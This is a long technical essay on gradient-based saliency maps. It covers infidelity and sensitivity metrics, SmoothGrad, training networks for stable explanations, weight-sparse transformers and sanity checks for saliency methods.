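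The lowest-infidelity explanation is therefore a smoothed integrated gradient. For Gaussian perturbations, Stein's lemma (a standard identity for Gaussian variables) reduces the formula to $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x - I)]$, which is SmoothGrad with noise of the same width as the perturbations. The resulting map is the best linear summary of how the original model responds to noise of that width, although it also describes a blurred surrogate, as critics of smoothing point out.

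Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reach a similar result in a different way. They look for the linear function whose slope best matches the model's slopes at noisy copies of the input. Under Gaussian noise, that function's slope is the SmoothGrad explanation, which approaches the raw gradient as the noise width shrinks to zero. On this account, the raw gradient is SmoothGrad with a width of zero, and a user who prefers it still has to justify that width.

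### What the theorems guarantee

Yeh and colleagues accept that infidelity may not capture everything people want from an explanation, so someone may have good reasons to use one other than $\Phi^*$. They therefore also propose smoothing an existing explanation to lower its infidelity. The smoothed explanation $\Phi_k$ at $x$ is a weighted average of the original explanation $\Phi$ at surrounding inputs $z$, with weights $k(x,z)$. When the weights are Gaussian and $\Phi$ is the gradient, $\Phi_k$ is SmoothGrad.

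Their Theorem 4.1 is about stability to small changes in the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi_k, f, x, r) \le \int \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, z, r)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

The max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation is at most the weighted average of the original's max-sensitivity in the neighbourhood. This bound is most useful where the original explanation jumps at a few points and is steady elsewhere. It does not account for cancellation between neighbours, so it can greatly understate the benefit of smoothing. In the sine example with a radius of 0.05, the raw gradient's max-sensitivity is 0.92 at $x = 0$ and higher at most other points. The bound therefore guarantees no improvement at 0, but smoothing with $s = 0.1$ reduces the max-sensitivity there to 0.12.

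Theorem 4.2 is about infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

The numerator of $C_1$ measures how much the model's response to a perturbation differs between $x$ and nearby inputs, and the denominator measures how badly the explanations at those nearby inputs predict the response at $x$. $C_1$ is small when the model responds similarly across the neighbourhood but the explanation varies widely.

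$C_2$ measures how little the neighbours' errors cancel. It is the square of their average error divided by the average of their squared errors, so it can't exceed 1. If some neighbouring explanations overestimate the change and others underestimate it, $C_2$ is close to 0. If they all make the same error, $C_2$ is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the error. Both constants are worst cases over all inputs.

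The bound is useful only when $C_1$ is below 1/4. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, but above 1/4 the denominator is negative, which makes the bound negative, and infidelity can't be negative. For the bound to show an improvement, $C_2$ must also be at most $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. This limit is 0.6 when $C_1$ is 0.04, but only 0.2 when $C_1$ is 0.16. Even then, the theorem compares the smoothed explanation's infidelity with the original's average infidelity around $x$, which Yeh and colleagues say is usually very close to the original's infidelity at $x$.

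Whether the conditions hold depends on the perturbation. For the sine function with $s = 0.1$ and a perturbation of 1, $C_1$ is about 0.007 and $C_2$ is about 0.02, so the theorem guarantees that smoothing removes about 98% of the average infidelity. With a perturbation of 0.01, the model's response varies as much as its gradient does, $C_1$ is about 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Yeh and colleagues don't report the constants for real networks, so the claim that smoothing improves faithfulness for image classifiers depends on measured infidelity.

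### Measured gains on image classifiers

They measured it on 50 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They smoothed each map over 200 copies of the image, shifting every pixel by a random amount of up to 0.2. One test on MNIST replaced the whole image with a noisy black one. The other tests blanked out square patches, and for these they multiplied each map by the image before scoring it. The last column gives the infidelity of $\Phi^*$, the explanation optimized for each test's perturbation.

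| Data and perturbation | Max-sensitivity, raw to smoothed | Infidelity, raw to smoothed | Infidelity of $\Phi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy black image | 0.86 to 0.23 | 4.12 to 1.84 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, squares | 0.56 to 0.28 | 2.38 to 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, squares | 1.15 to 1.15 | 15.99 to 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, squares | 1.16 to 0.59 | 0.25 to 0.24 | 0.04 |

The MNIST result in the top row is a clear counterexample to the idea that more stable explanations are always less faithful, since the maps became much steadier and their infidelity fell by 55%. This was the largest drop, compared with 21% for squares on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. Yeh and colleagues write that SmoothGrad improved both measures for every explanation on every dataset, but the max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 was the same to two decimal places. Smoothing integrated gradients lowered their infidelity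 on CIFAR-10 by less than 1%.

Smaller scores don't explain these gains, because Yeh and colleagues multiplied each map by the constant that gave it the best result before calculating infidelity. In the one-variable sine example, this rescaling would make the raw and smoothed gradients equally good, since multiplying by the right number can correct any slope. With many pixels, rescaling can't correct a map that gives the wrong pixels the highest scores.

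Smoothing closed only part of the infidelity gap between the raw gradient and $\Phi^*$, and very little of it on ImageNet. There, $\Phi^*$ had the lowest infidelity but was less stable than the raw gradient, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33 compared with 1.16.

When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. A user who chose the radius by stability alone would pick one larger than the radius that minimizes infidelity.

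They also tested whether people could use the maps. Each image had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture, and another, trained on images that often contradicted their captions, relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the classifier used.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
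| Raw gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Optimized for infidelity | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Each participant judged each explanation method once per classifier, so there were 32 guesses per method. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad therefore differed by only one guess, and both did about as well as chance. The optimized explanation did far better, but its perturbation removed the left or right half of the image, which is the same distinction participants had to make. The study is good evidence for matching the perturbation to the question, but it provides almost no evidence for smoothing.

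### Why the trade-off proofs still hold

Ye and Farnia measure the distance between the smoothed map and the raw gradient, while Yeh and colleagues measure errors in predicting output changes. Smoothing can increase this distance while reducing the prediction errors. In the sine example at $x = 0$, smoothing with $s = 0.1$ moves the slope 1.73 away from the raw gradient but cuts the squared prediction error over a step of 1 from 3.64 to 0.03. The two standards agree in the limit of very small perturbations.

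The mathematics therefore doesn't determine which changes a user should care about. One argument against the raw gradient doesn't depend on infidelity. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a person learns from an explanation after already seeing the model's output. It defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. Complexity means how well the functions in the set can fit random labels.

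One of their cases closely resembles the sine example. Suppose a person knows only that the model is differentiable and stays within a small distance of some straight line or plane. They can't learn anything about how the model behaves elsewhere from its correct gradient at one point, because a tiny ripple around that point can produce any gradient there without changing the function at the other data points.

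Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative when the model's gradient is guaranteed to change slowly throughout a neighbourhood, provided gradients are bounded in size. SmoothGrad does not give this guarantee, because averaging makes its map steady even if the underlying gradient fluctuates wildly. Günther and colleagues also expect many of their results to carry over to gradients smoothed over small neighbourhoods. Their work weakens the claim that the raw gradient is the natural standard, but it does not show that light smoothing solves the problem.

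### Does the test decide the winner?

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for explanations. However well a linear explanation fits a model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least the distance between the model and the closest linear function. If the model is far from linear, no single linear explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood.

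They also tested this on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national health and economic data. For 100 test points, they perturbed the input features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction if those features are unimportant. When they set the features to zero, LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best. The model and the explanations were the same in both tests, so the change in perturbation caused the reversal.

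Papers that report "infidelity" may therefore be measuring quite different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that Gaussian perturbations test robustness to noise, while sparse perturbations test the effect of removing features. *FRInGe* (2026) uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02, which is close to testing the local slope. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces square patches and treats its scores as valid only for that procedure.

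Some choices of perturbation make the test circular. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that a metric may closely resemble the method it evaluates, and then it mostly measures that resemblance. Infidelity under Gaussian noise is an extreme example, since SmoothGrad with the same noise width necessarily scores best. Yeh and colleagues avoided this by using black images and squares, for which SmoothGrad isn't the optimal explanation. This makes their gains more convincing, though the gains are smaller on large photographs.

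Blanking out part of an image creates a different problem, because the network never saw such images in training. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) includes infidelity among the measures with this problem. The class score may drop because important pixels are missing or just because the image is unlike the training data. An explanation could then achieve low infidelity by describing how the network behaves on images it will never be given in use.

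An older alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset and retrains the network so that the altered images are familiar to it. Cai and colleagues show that this test is also distorted, because pixels with large negative scores stay in the image and often overlap with the object. The retrained network learns to use them and remains accurate, which makes a good explanation look bad.

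Fidelity metrics have also done poorly in direct tests. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) applied existing metrics to decision trees, whose exact explanations can be read off the tree. Even the best metric deviated by 30% from the value a perfect explanation should get, and they concluded that none was reliable enough for real use. Decision trees change their output in sudden jumps, so the size of the error may not carry over to neural networks. But if metrics of this kind can be so far off, a 4% improvement in infidelity, like the one on ImageNet, is weak evidence of greater faithfulness.

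Perturbation metrics can also contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares infidelity with two measures based only on the highest-scoring input features. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's score when only those features remain, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when they are removed, so higher is better. The paper's example is a model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all are on. Switching off each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity is calculated from these single changes, and the other two measures are calculated from each explanation's top two features.

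| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. The explanation with a perfect infidelity score gives low scores to the third and fourth features. This is correct when only one feature changes, but switching both off together lowers the model's score by 19. A smoothed map with lower infidelity could likewise do worse on a test that removes several input features at once.

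Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims and which comparisons count, and that the intended use must justify both choices. Their example is credit decisions. American lenders that refuse a loan must state the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding them by comparing the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. This comparison involves a large change, and a raw gradient could be badly wrong about its effect. But the official guidance also describes comparisons with the average applicant and with the average among those who narrowly passed, so the intended use narrows the choice of comparison without determining it.

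## The view that the model should be made stable, not the explanation

Smoothing a saliency map does not change the network. If the network reacts abruptly to small changes in the input, its exact gradient changes abruptly too, and *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation has to reflect this. On this view, people should demand stable scores only when the model is stable. An erratic map is useful because it shows that the model is erratic, and the remedy is to train a smoother or simpler model and explain that one with the usual tools.

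Tan and Tian prove that SmoothGrad trades faithfulness for robustness, and also that a model's own robustness determines how robust its explanations are. A robust model therefore gives robust explanations without anyone having to blur the function first. However, the robust model may take more compute to train or be less accurate.

### Which kind of robustness matters

A model is usually called robust if its output barely changes when the input changes slightly. This is enough to make some explanations stable too. Suppose a tool scores each input feature by how far the output falls when that feature is set to zero. Each score is the difference between two outputs, so if the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance the input moves, the score changes by at most $2L$ per unit.

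For gradient maps to be steady, the function must meet a stronger condition, low *curvature*, which means that its slope changes slowly. The function $x + 0.001\sin(2000x)$ stays within 0.001 of a straight line, yet its gradient swings between −1 and 3. Moving the input from 0 to about 0.0016 takes the gradient from 3 to −1, while the output changes by only about 0.0016.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work out what controls this in a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $H$ is the activation function. Between two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the gradient changes by at most

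$$\left(\sup_z |H''(z)|\right)\,\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\|$$

The first factor is the greatest curvature of the activation function, and the second is the squared length of the weight vector. Training can reduce either one. For ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, the formula gives no finite limit.

Making a model smooth doesn't remove instability that the explanation method adds. Subhash and colleagues point out that the outputs of some explanation methods change faster than the function they explain. The features LIME selects also vary with the random seed, even when the model and the input stay the same.

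### Smooth activation functions

Softplus is a version of ReLU with a rounded corner:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ nearly reproduces ReLU, and a small one rounds the corner more. The curvature never exceeds $\beta/4$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a weight vector of length 2, the gradient of the one-layer model therefore changes by at most 0.9 per unit of distance.

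In their 2025 paper on the explanation gap, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks on Imagenette with each activation function. With softplus at $\beta = 0.9$, the expected frequency of the raw gradient maps fell from 0.390 to 0.202. SmoothGrad had lowered the ReLU network's expected frequency by much less, and had introduced an explanation gap. The softplus network's raw gradient has a gap of zero, as any raw gradient does, so the map describes the softplus network exactly, but the softplus and ReLU networks don't necessarily compute the same thing.

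The experiment also provides little information about accuracy, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network at a preset validation accuracy. They did this to keep the comparison fair, since ReLU networks learn faster. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) compared accuracies in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They trained a ResNet50 on Imagenette in several ways and searched for small input changes that would alter its gradient map as much as possible. Their sensitivity score is roughly the distance between the original and altered maps after scaling both to length 1, so 0 means the map kept its pattern.

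| Training method | Accuracy | Map sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with ReLU | 77% | 0.61 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

Training with softplus from the start made the maps much steadier but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Switching to softplus after training made them steadier still, but the network's accuracy was only 10%, no better than guessing among Imagenette's ten classes.

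In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a similar swap after training. They kept the ReLU network for predictions and replaced its activations with softplus only when computing the explanation. This leaves the predictions unchanged, but the map describes the softplus network, which is again a surrogate. The 10% shows how far such a surrogate can be from the model. A larger $\beta$ would bring the surrogate closer to the model but also restore some of the instability.

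The last row of the table used a learning rate close to the highest at which training still works, with no penalty or new activation function. At such a rate, the optimizer overshoots narrow valleys in the training loss and settles in flatter ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealized assumptions, that this also lowers the network's curvature with respect to its input. Penalizing the input gradient worked about as well but made training roughly four times slower.

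Both methods produced networks that were more accurate and more stable than the baseline, so a stable model doesn't have to be less accurate. However, the baseline's accuracy was well below the 96.3% that Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary network reached on the same dataset. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained only from scratch on small datasets, and they leave larger datasets and pretrained transformers to future work.

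The benefit also depended on the type of explanation. People often explain vision transformers with *attention maps*, which show how strongly the network draws on each patch of the image. Methods that steadied gradient maps often failed to steady attention maps and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace this to softmax, the step that makes each set of attention weights add up to 1. Removing this normalization allowed a high learning rate to help attention maps too, but it prevents the reuse of pretrained weights.

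### Training against attacks

In *adversarial training*, a program looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. This is meant to protect predictions, but it often affects explanations too. In an appendix to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had lower max-sensitivity and lower infidelity for every explanation method they tried.

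The third view predicts this result, in which stability and faithfulness improve together. The infidelity comparison needs some care, though, because each explanation is scored against its own network. Infidelity is a squared error, so halving all of a network's outputs would divide its gradient's infidelity by four without making the gradient better at ranking pixels. If adversarial training makes the output respond less to perturbations, that could explain part of the drop in infidelity.

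Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, question the link between robust predictions and robust explanations. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with increasing amounts of adversarial training, then tried to alter each image until its explanation map resembled that of a different image. With the strongest training, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 34.9%, and the distance between the two maps after these alterations nearly doubled, from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of $10^{-7}$).

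But the maps were also further apart before the attack, at 18.6 compared with 10.4, so the attack closed 40% of the distance on the ordinary network and 38% on the most robust one. The same paper introduces a training method that made explanations easier to manipulate and left the robustness of predictions unchanged. Accuracy under attack is therefore a poor guide to how stable the maps are, though curvature may still govern gradient maps.

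A more direct approach is to train for stable explanations. People mostly look at the few highest-scoring input features, so Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, designed a method called R2ET to keep those features on top. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\big(I_i(x) - I_j(x)\big) + \lambda_2\,\|H(x)\|$$

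Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $I_i(x)$ is the gradient score of the $i$-th ranked input feature, $k$ is the number of top features to protect out of $n$, and $H(x)$ now stands for the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two extra terms. The first term widens the gap between the scores of the top features and the rest, and the second makes that gap change more slowly as the input changes. If two features' scores differ by 0.3 and the gap can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, no input change smaller than 0.15 can swap their ranks.

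Chen, Guo and colleagues attacked the feature rankings on eight datasets and measured the percentage of top features that stayed on top. They protected 8 features in the bank customer dataset and 50 in each of the other three datasets shown here. The ADHD dataset consists of brain networks.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | R2ET | R2ET without the curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
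| Bank | 83.0 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 56.0 | 85.7 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 59.4 | 71.6 | 60.7 |

R2ET helped a great deal on MNIST and ADHD. On the bank data, the full method did slightly worse than ordinary training, while the version without the curvature term kept every top feature in place. A fast version of adversarial training aimed at the rankings beat ordinary training on only three of the eight datasets. The R2ET models' AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes, stayed within 0.02 of the ordinary model's, but the comparison excluded models outside that range.

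R2ET also changes what the network relies on. At each training step it rewards keeping the feature ranking from the step before, so features that happen to rank high early may stay there. The map can describe the trained network accurately, but its ranking is stable partly because training rewarded stability. Another network with equal accuracy might have relied on other features.

### A filter inside the network

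Bhusal and colleagues combine adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, they blur each *feature map*, the grid of activations that one filter produces across the image, and add a learned mixture of the blurred maps back to the originals. This smoothing is part of the network during both training and prediction, so, unlike with SmoothGrad, the explanation describes the same model that makes the predictions.

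They compared three versions of each network: ordinary, adversarially trained, and adversarially trained with the filter. When they added noise to the images without changing the predicted class, adversarial training made the maps more similar to the originals, and the filter made them more similar still.

The results were different for *relative output stability*, which compares how much the map changes with how much the model's output changes. A high score means that the map changes a lot while the output hardly changes, so lower scores are better. The table gives the scores for raw gradient maps.

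| Dataset | Version | Accuracy | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial with filter | 80.3% | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial with filter | 80.8% | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial with filter | 66.6% | 2.77 |

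Adversarial training raised the score (higher is worse) on all three datasets, by 19% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on Imagenette. The filter reversed about two thirds of the increase on Fashion-MNIST and more than three quarters on Imagenette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. The pattern was the same for integrated gradients, although the paper reports the filtered CIFAR-10 score as 4.36 in one place and 4.16 in another. The ordinary network scored 4.25, so only 4.16 would mean that the filter reversed the whole increase.

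The score measures how much the map changes relative to the output, so it can get worse even when the maps become steadier. If a map moves by 0.6 while the output moves by 0.3, the ratio is 2. If adversarial training cuts these to 0.3 and 0.1, the map moves half as much, but the ratio rises to 3. Some of the increase may therefore come from smaller changes in the output, which adversarial training is meant to produce. The two findings are compatible, and which one matters depends on whether the user wants maps that stay the same for similar images or maps that change only when the output does.

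The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. On Imagenette, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 29.2% with adversarial training and to 33.4% with the filter. The scores for the maps don't reflect this increase, because Bhusal and colleagues calculated them only on images that all three versions classified correctly. On those images, the adversarially trained networks had faithfulness scores similar to or better than those of the ordinary networks in most cases, as measured by a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels.

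Bhusal and colleagues also showed raw gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who didn't know which network had produced each map. On a five-point scale, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 for the adversarially trained one and 3.14 for the version with the filter. Yet the ordinary network was about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two, so clearer maps can evidently make a less accurate model look more trustworthy.

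### Language models made mostly of zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, though they aimed more to make circuits readable than to make them stable. Many earlier methods simplify a trained model's activations before looking for circuits, and Gao and colleagues warn that the results may partly reflect the simplification. They instead trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, so that the circuits would be simple from the start.

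After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

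Each circuit was the smallest set of components found that could do the task while every other component stayed fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the string.

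Another circuit counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is good evidence that the circuit captured something real, because it concerned inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

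Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero also makes the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improves both its ability and its readability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" and describes having to train a new model as a downside.

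A simple model doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit either. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the small circuits on two of three language tasks and, less clearly, on the third. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task: following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, so the method can assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do. That circuit had about 30 components, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

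Drori also tested prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. Drori pruned one sparse model 100 times on such prompts, changing only the random seed, and 77 runs met the performance target. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero. Those circuits followed the second rule, which the model could not have been relying on.

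The model was the same in every run, so the instability came from the pruning procedure, as Drori says. Drori draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori's version of the procedure also set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of task circuits, and its evidence is more favourable. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, unlike in dense models.

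### The model already in use

Retraining doesn't help someone who needs to explain a decision that a model has already made. If a hospital's classifier missed a collapsed lung last week, a faithful map of a smoother replacement shows which pixels the replacement would have used, and the original may have used quite different ones. Ye and Farnia trained two ImageNet networks in the same way, and even these shared few of their top pixels. A new activation function or adversarial training could increase the difference.

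The hospital could deploy the smoother model, and the explanations would then describe the model that makes the decisions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how accurate the new model is. A high learning rate improved accuracy in Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments, but Bhusal and colleagues measured losses of accuracy on Imagenette that few hospitals would accept in exchange for steadier maps.

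Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two models instead. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, and trained *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed a component that tracked the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to transfer the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

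The bridged sparse model is a surrogate for the dense one, so an explanation of it may again be unfaithful to the dense model. Gao and colleagues could at least test this by intervening on the dense model, though they call these two results preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests, because explaining everything a leading model does would take too many resources.

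## Whether a stable saliency map depends on the trained model

Training a smoother network or smoothing its saliency maps can make the maps more stable, but neither helps explain the network if the maps would look much the same for a network that had learned nothing. An *edge detector*, which marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, is an extreme case. Given a photograph of a bird, it traces the bird's outline. It uses no model and no random seed, so its output for that photograph is the same on every run, even after the network is retrained.

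*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compared saliency maps from an image classifier with the output of an edge detector and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. An edge map is harder to spot than a constant map because it changes with each image and falls on the object, so a viewer may take it for evidence that the network recognized the object. The paper therefore proposed two tests, each comparing the trained network's map with the map of a network that can't have learned the task. If the two look alike, the trained network's map is no use for debugging that network.

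### Randomizing the weights

The first test replaces learned weights with random numbers. Its *cascading* version randomizes the top layer, which produces the class scores, and computes a new map for the same image. It then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

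Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, SSIM, and a measure based on the directions of edges. The rank correlation is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it both with the signed scores and with absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel raises or lowers the class score. The two versions can give opposite results: if three pixels' scores change from (−3, 2, −1) to (3, −2, 1), the rank correlation is 1 with absolute values but −1 with signed scores.

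The raw gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the layers' weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. *Guided Backprop* and *Guided Grad-CAM* failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Backprop calculates the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map.

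Integrated gradients gave a mixed result on Inception v3. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several more steps of randomization. Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure, since by SSIM its Inception maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

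### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, the researchers shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 8, and train a network until it gets more than 95% of these labels right. The shuffled labels have no relation to the images, so the network can only memorize them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compare its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images.

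Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The maps from the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backprop's maps changed too, but they still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could find them plausible. The maps from integrated gradients mostly changed sign and kept the digit's shape.

### How a random network can trace an outline

Part of the reason lies in the architecture of image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single layer, which slides a small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$ is

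$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where the $w_{km}$ are the filter's nine weights and $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. In a flat part of the image, the ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. The gradient can differ only where the pattern of active ReLUs changes, which happens near edges.

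For example, a filter with the arbitrary weights 2, −3 and 2 can be applied to a long row of pixels whose values jump from 1 to 5. The gradient is 1 at every pixel except the three around the jump, where it is −1, 4 and −1, so the map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they do not prove it. They also cite theoretical work in which Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image.

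Integrated gradients usually multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and a blank one. On MNIST the background is black, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape appears in the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication and repeated the weight test on Inception. The maps looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the usual version. So these maps look unchanged because of the multiplication by the image, not the averaging along a path.

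### The effect of smoothing

SmoothGrad's surrogate averages the network's own outputs, so changing the weights changes the surrogate and, in general, the map. For a linear model, SmoothGrad returns exactly the model's weights, as the raw gradient does. Its result in the shuffled-label test is consistent with the view that a smoothed map can still depend on the model.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested Guided Backprop and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, on models that draw boxes around the things they recognize. They scored by eye how much the maps of 15 detections changed when the detector's weights were randomized, with higher scores for more change. Adding SmoothGrad altered none of the scores, although such a coarse scale could miss small effects. The detector mattered more. Guided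 Backprop scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 1 on Faster R-CNN, an older detector. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backprop works much like the plain gradient on it.

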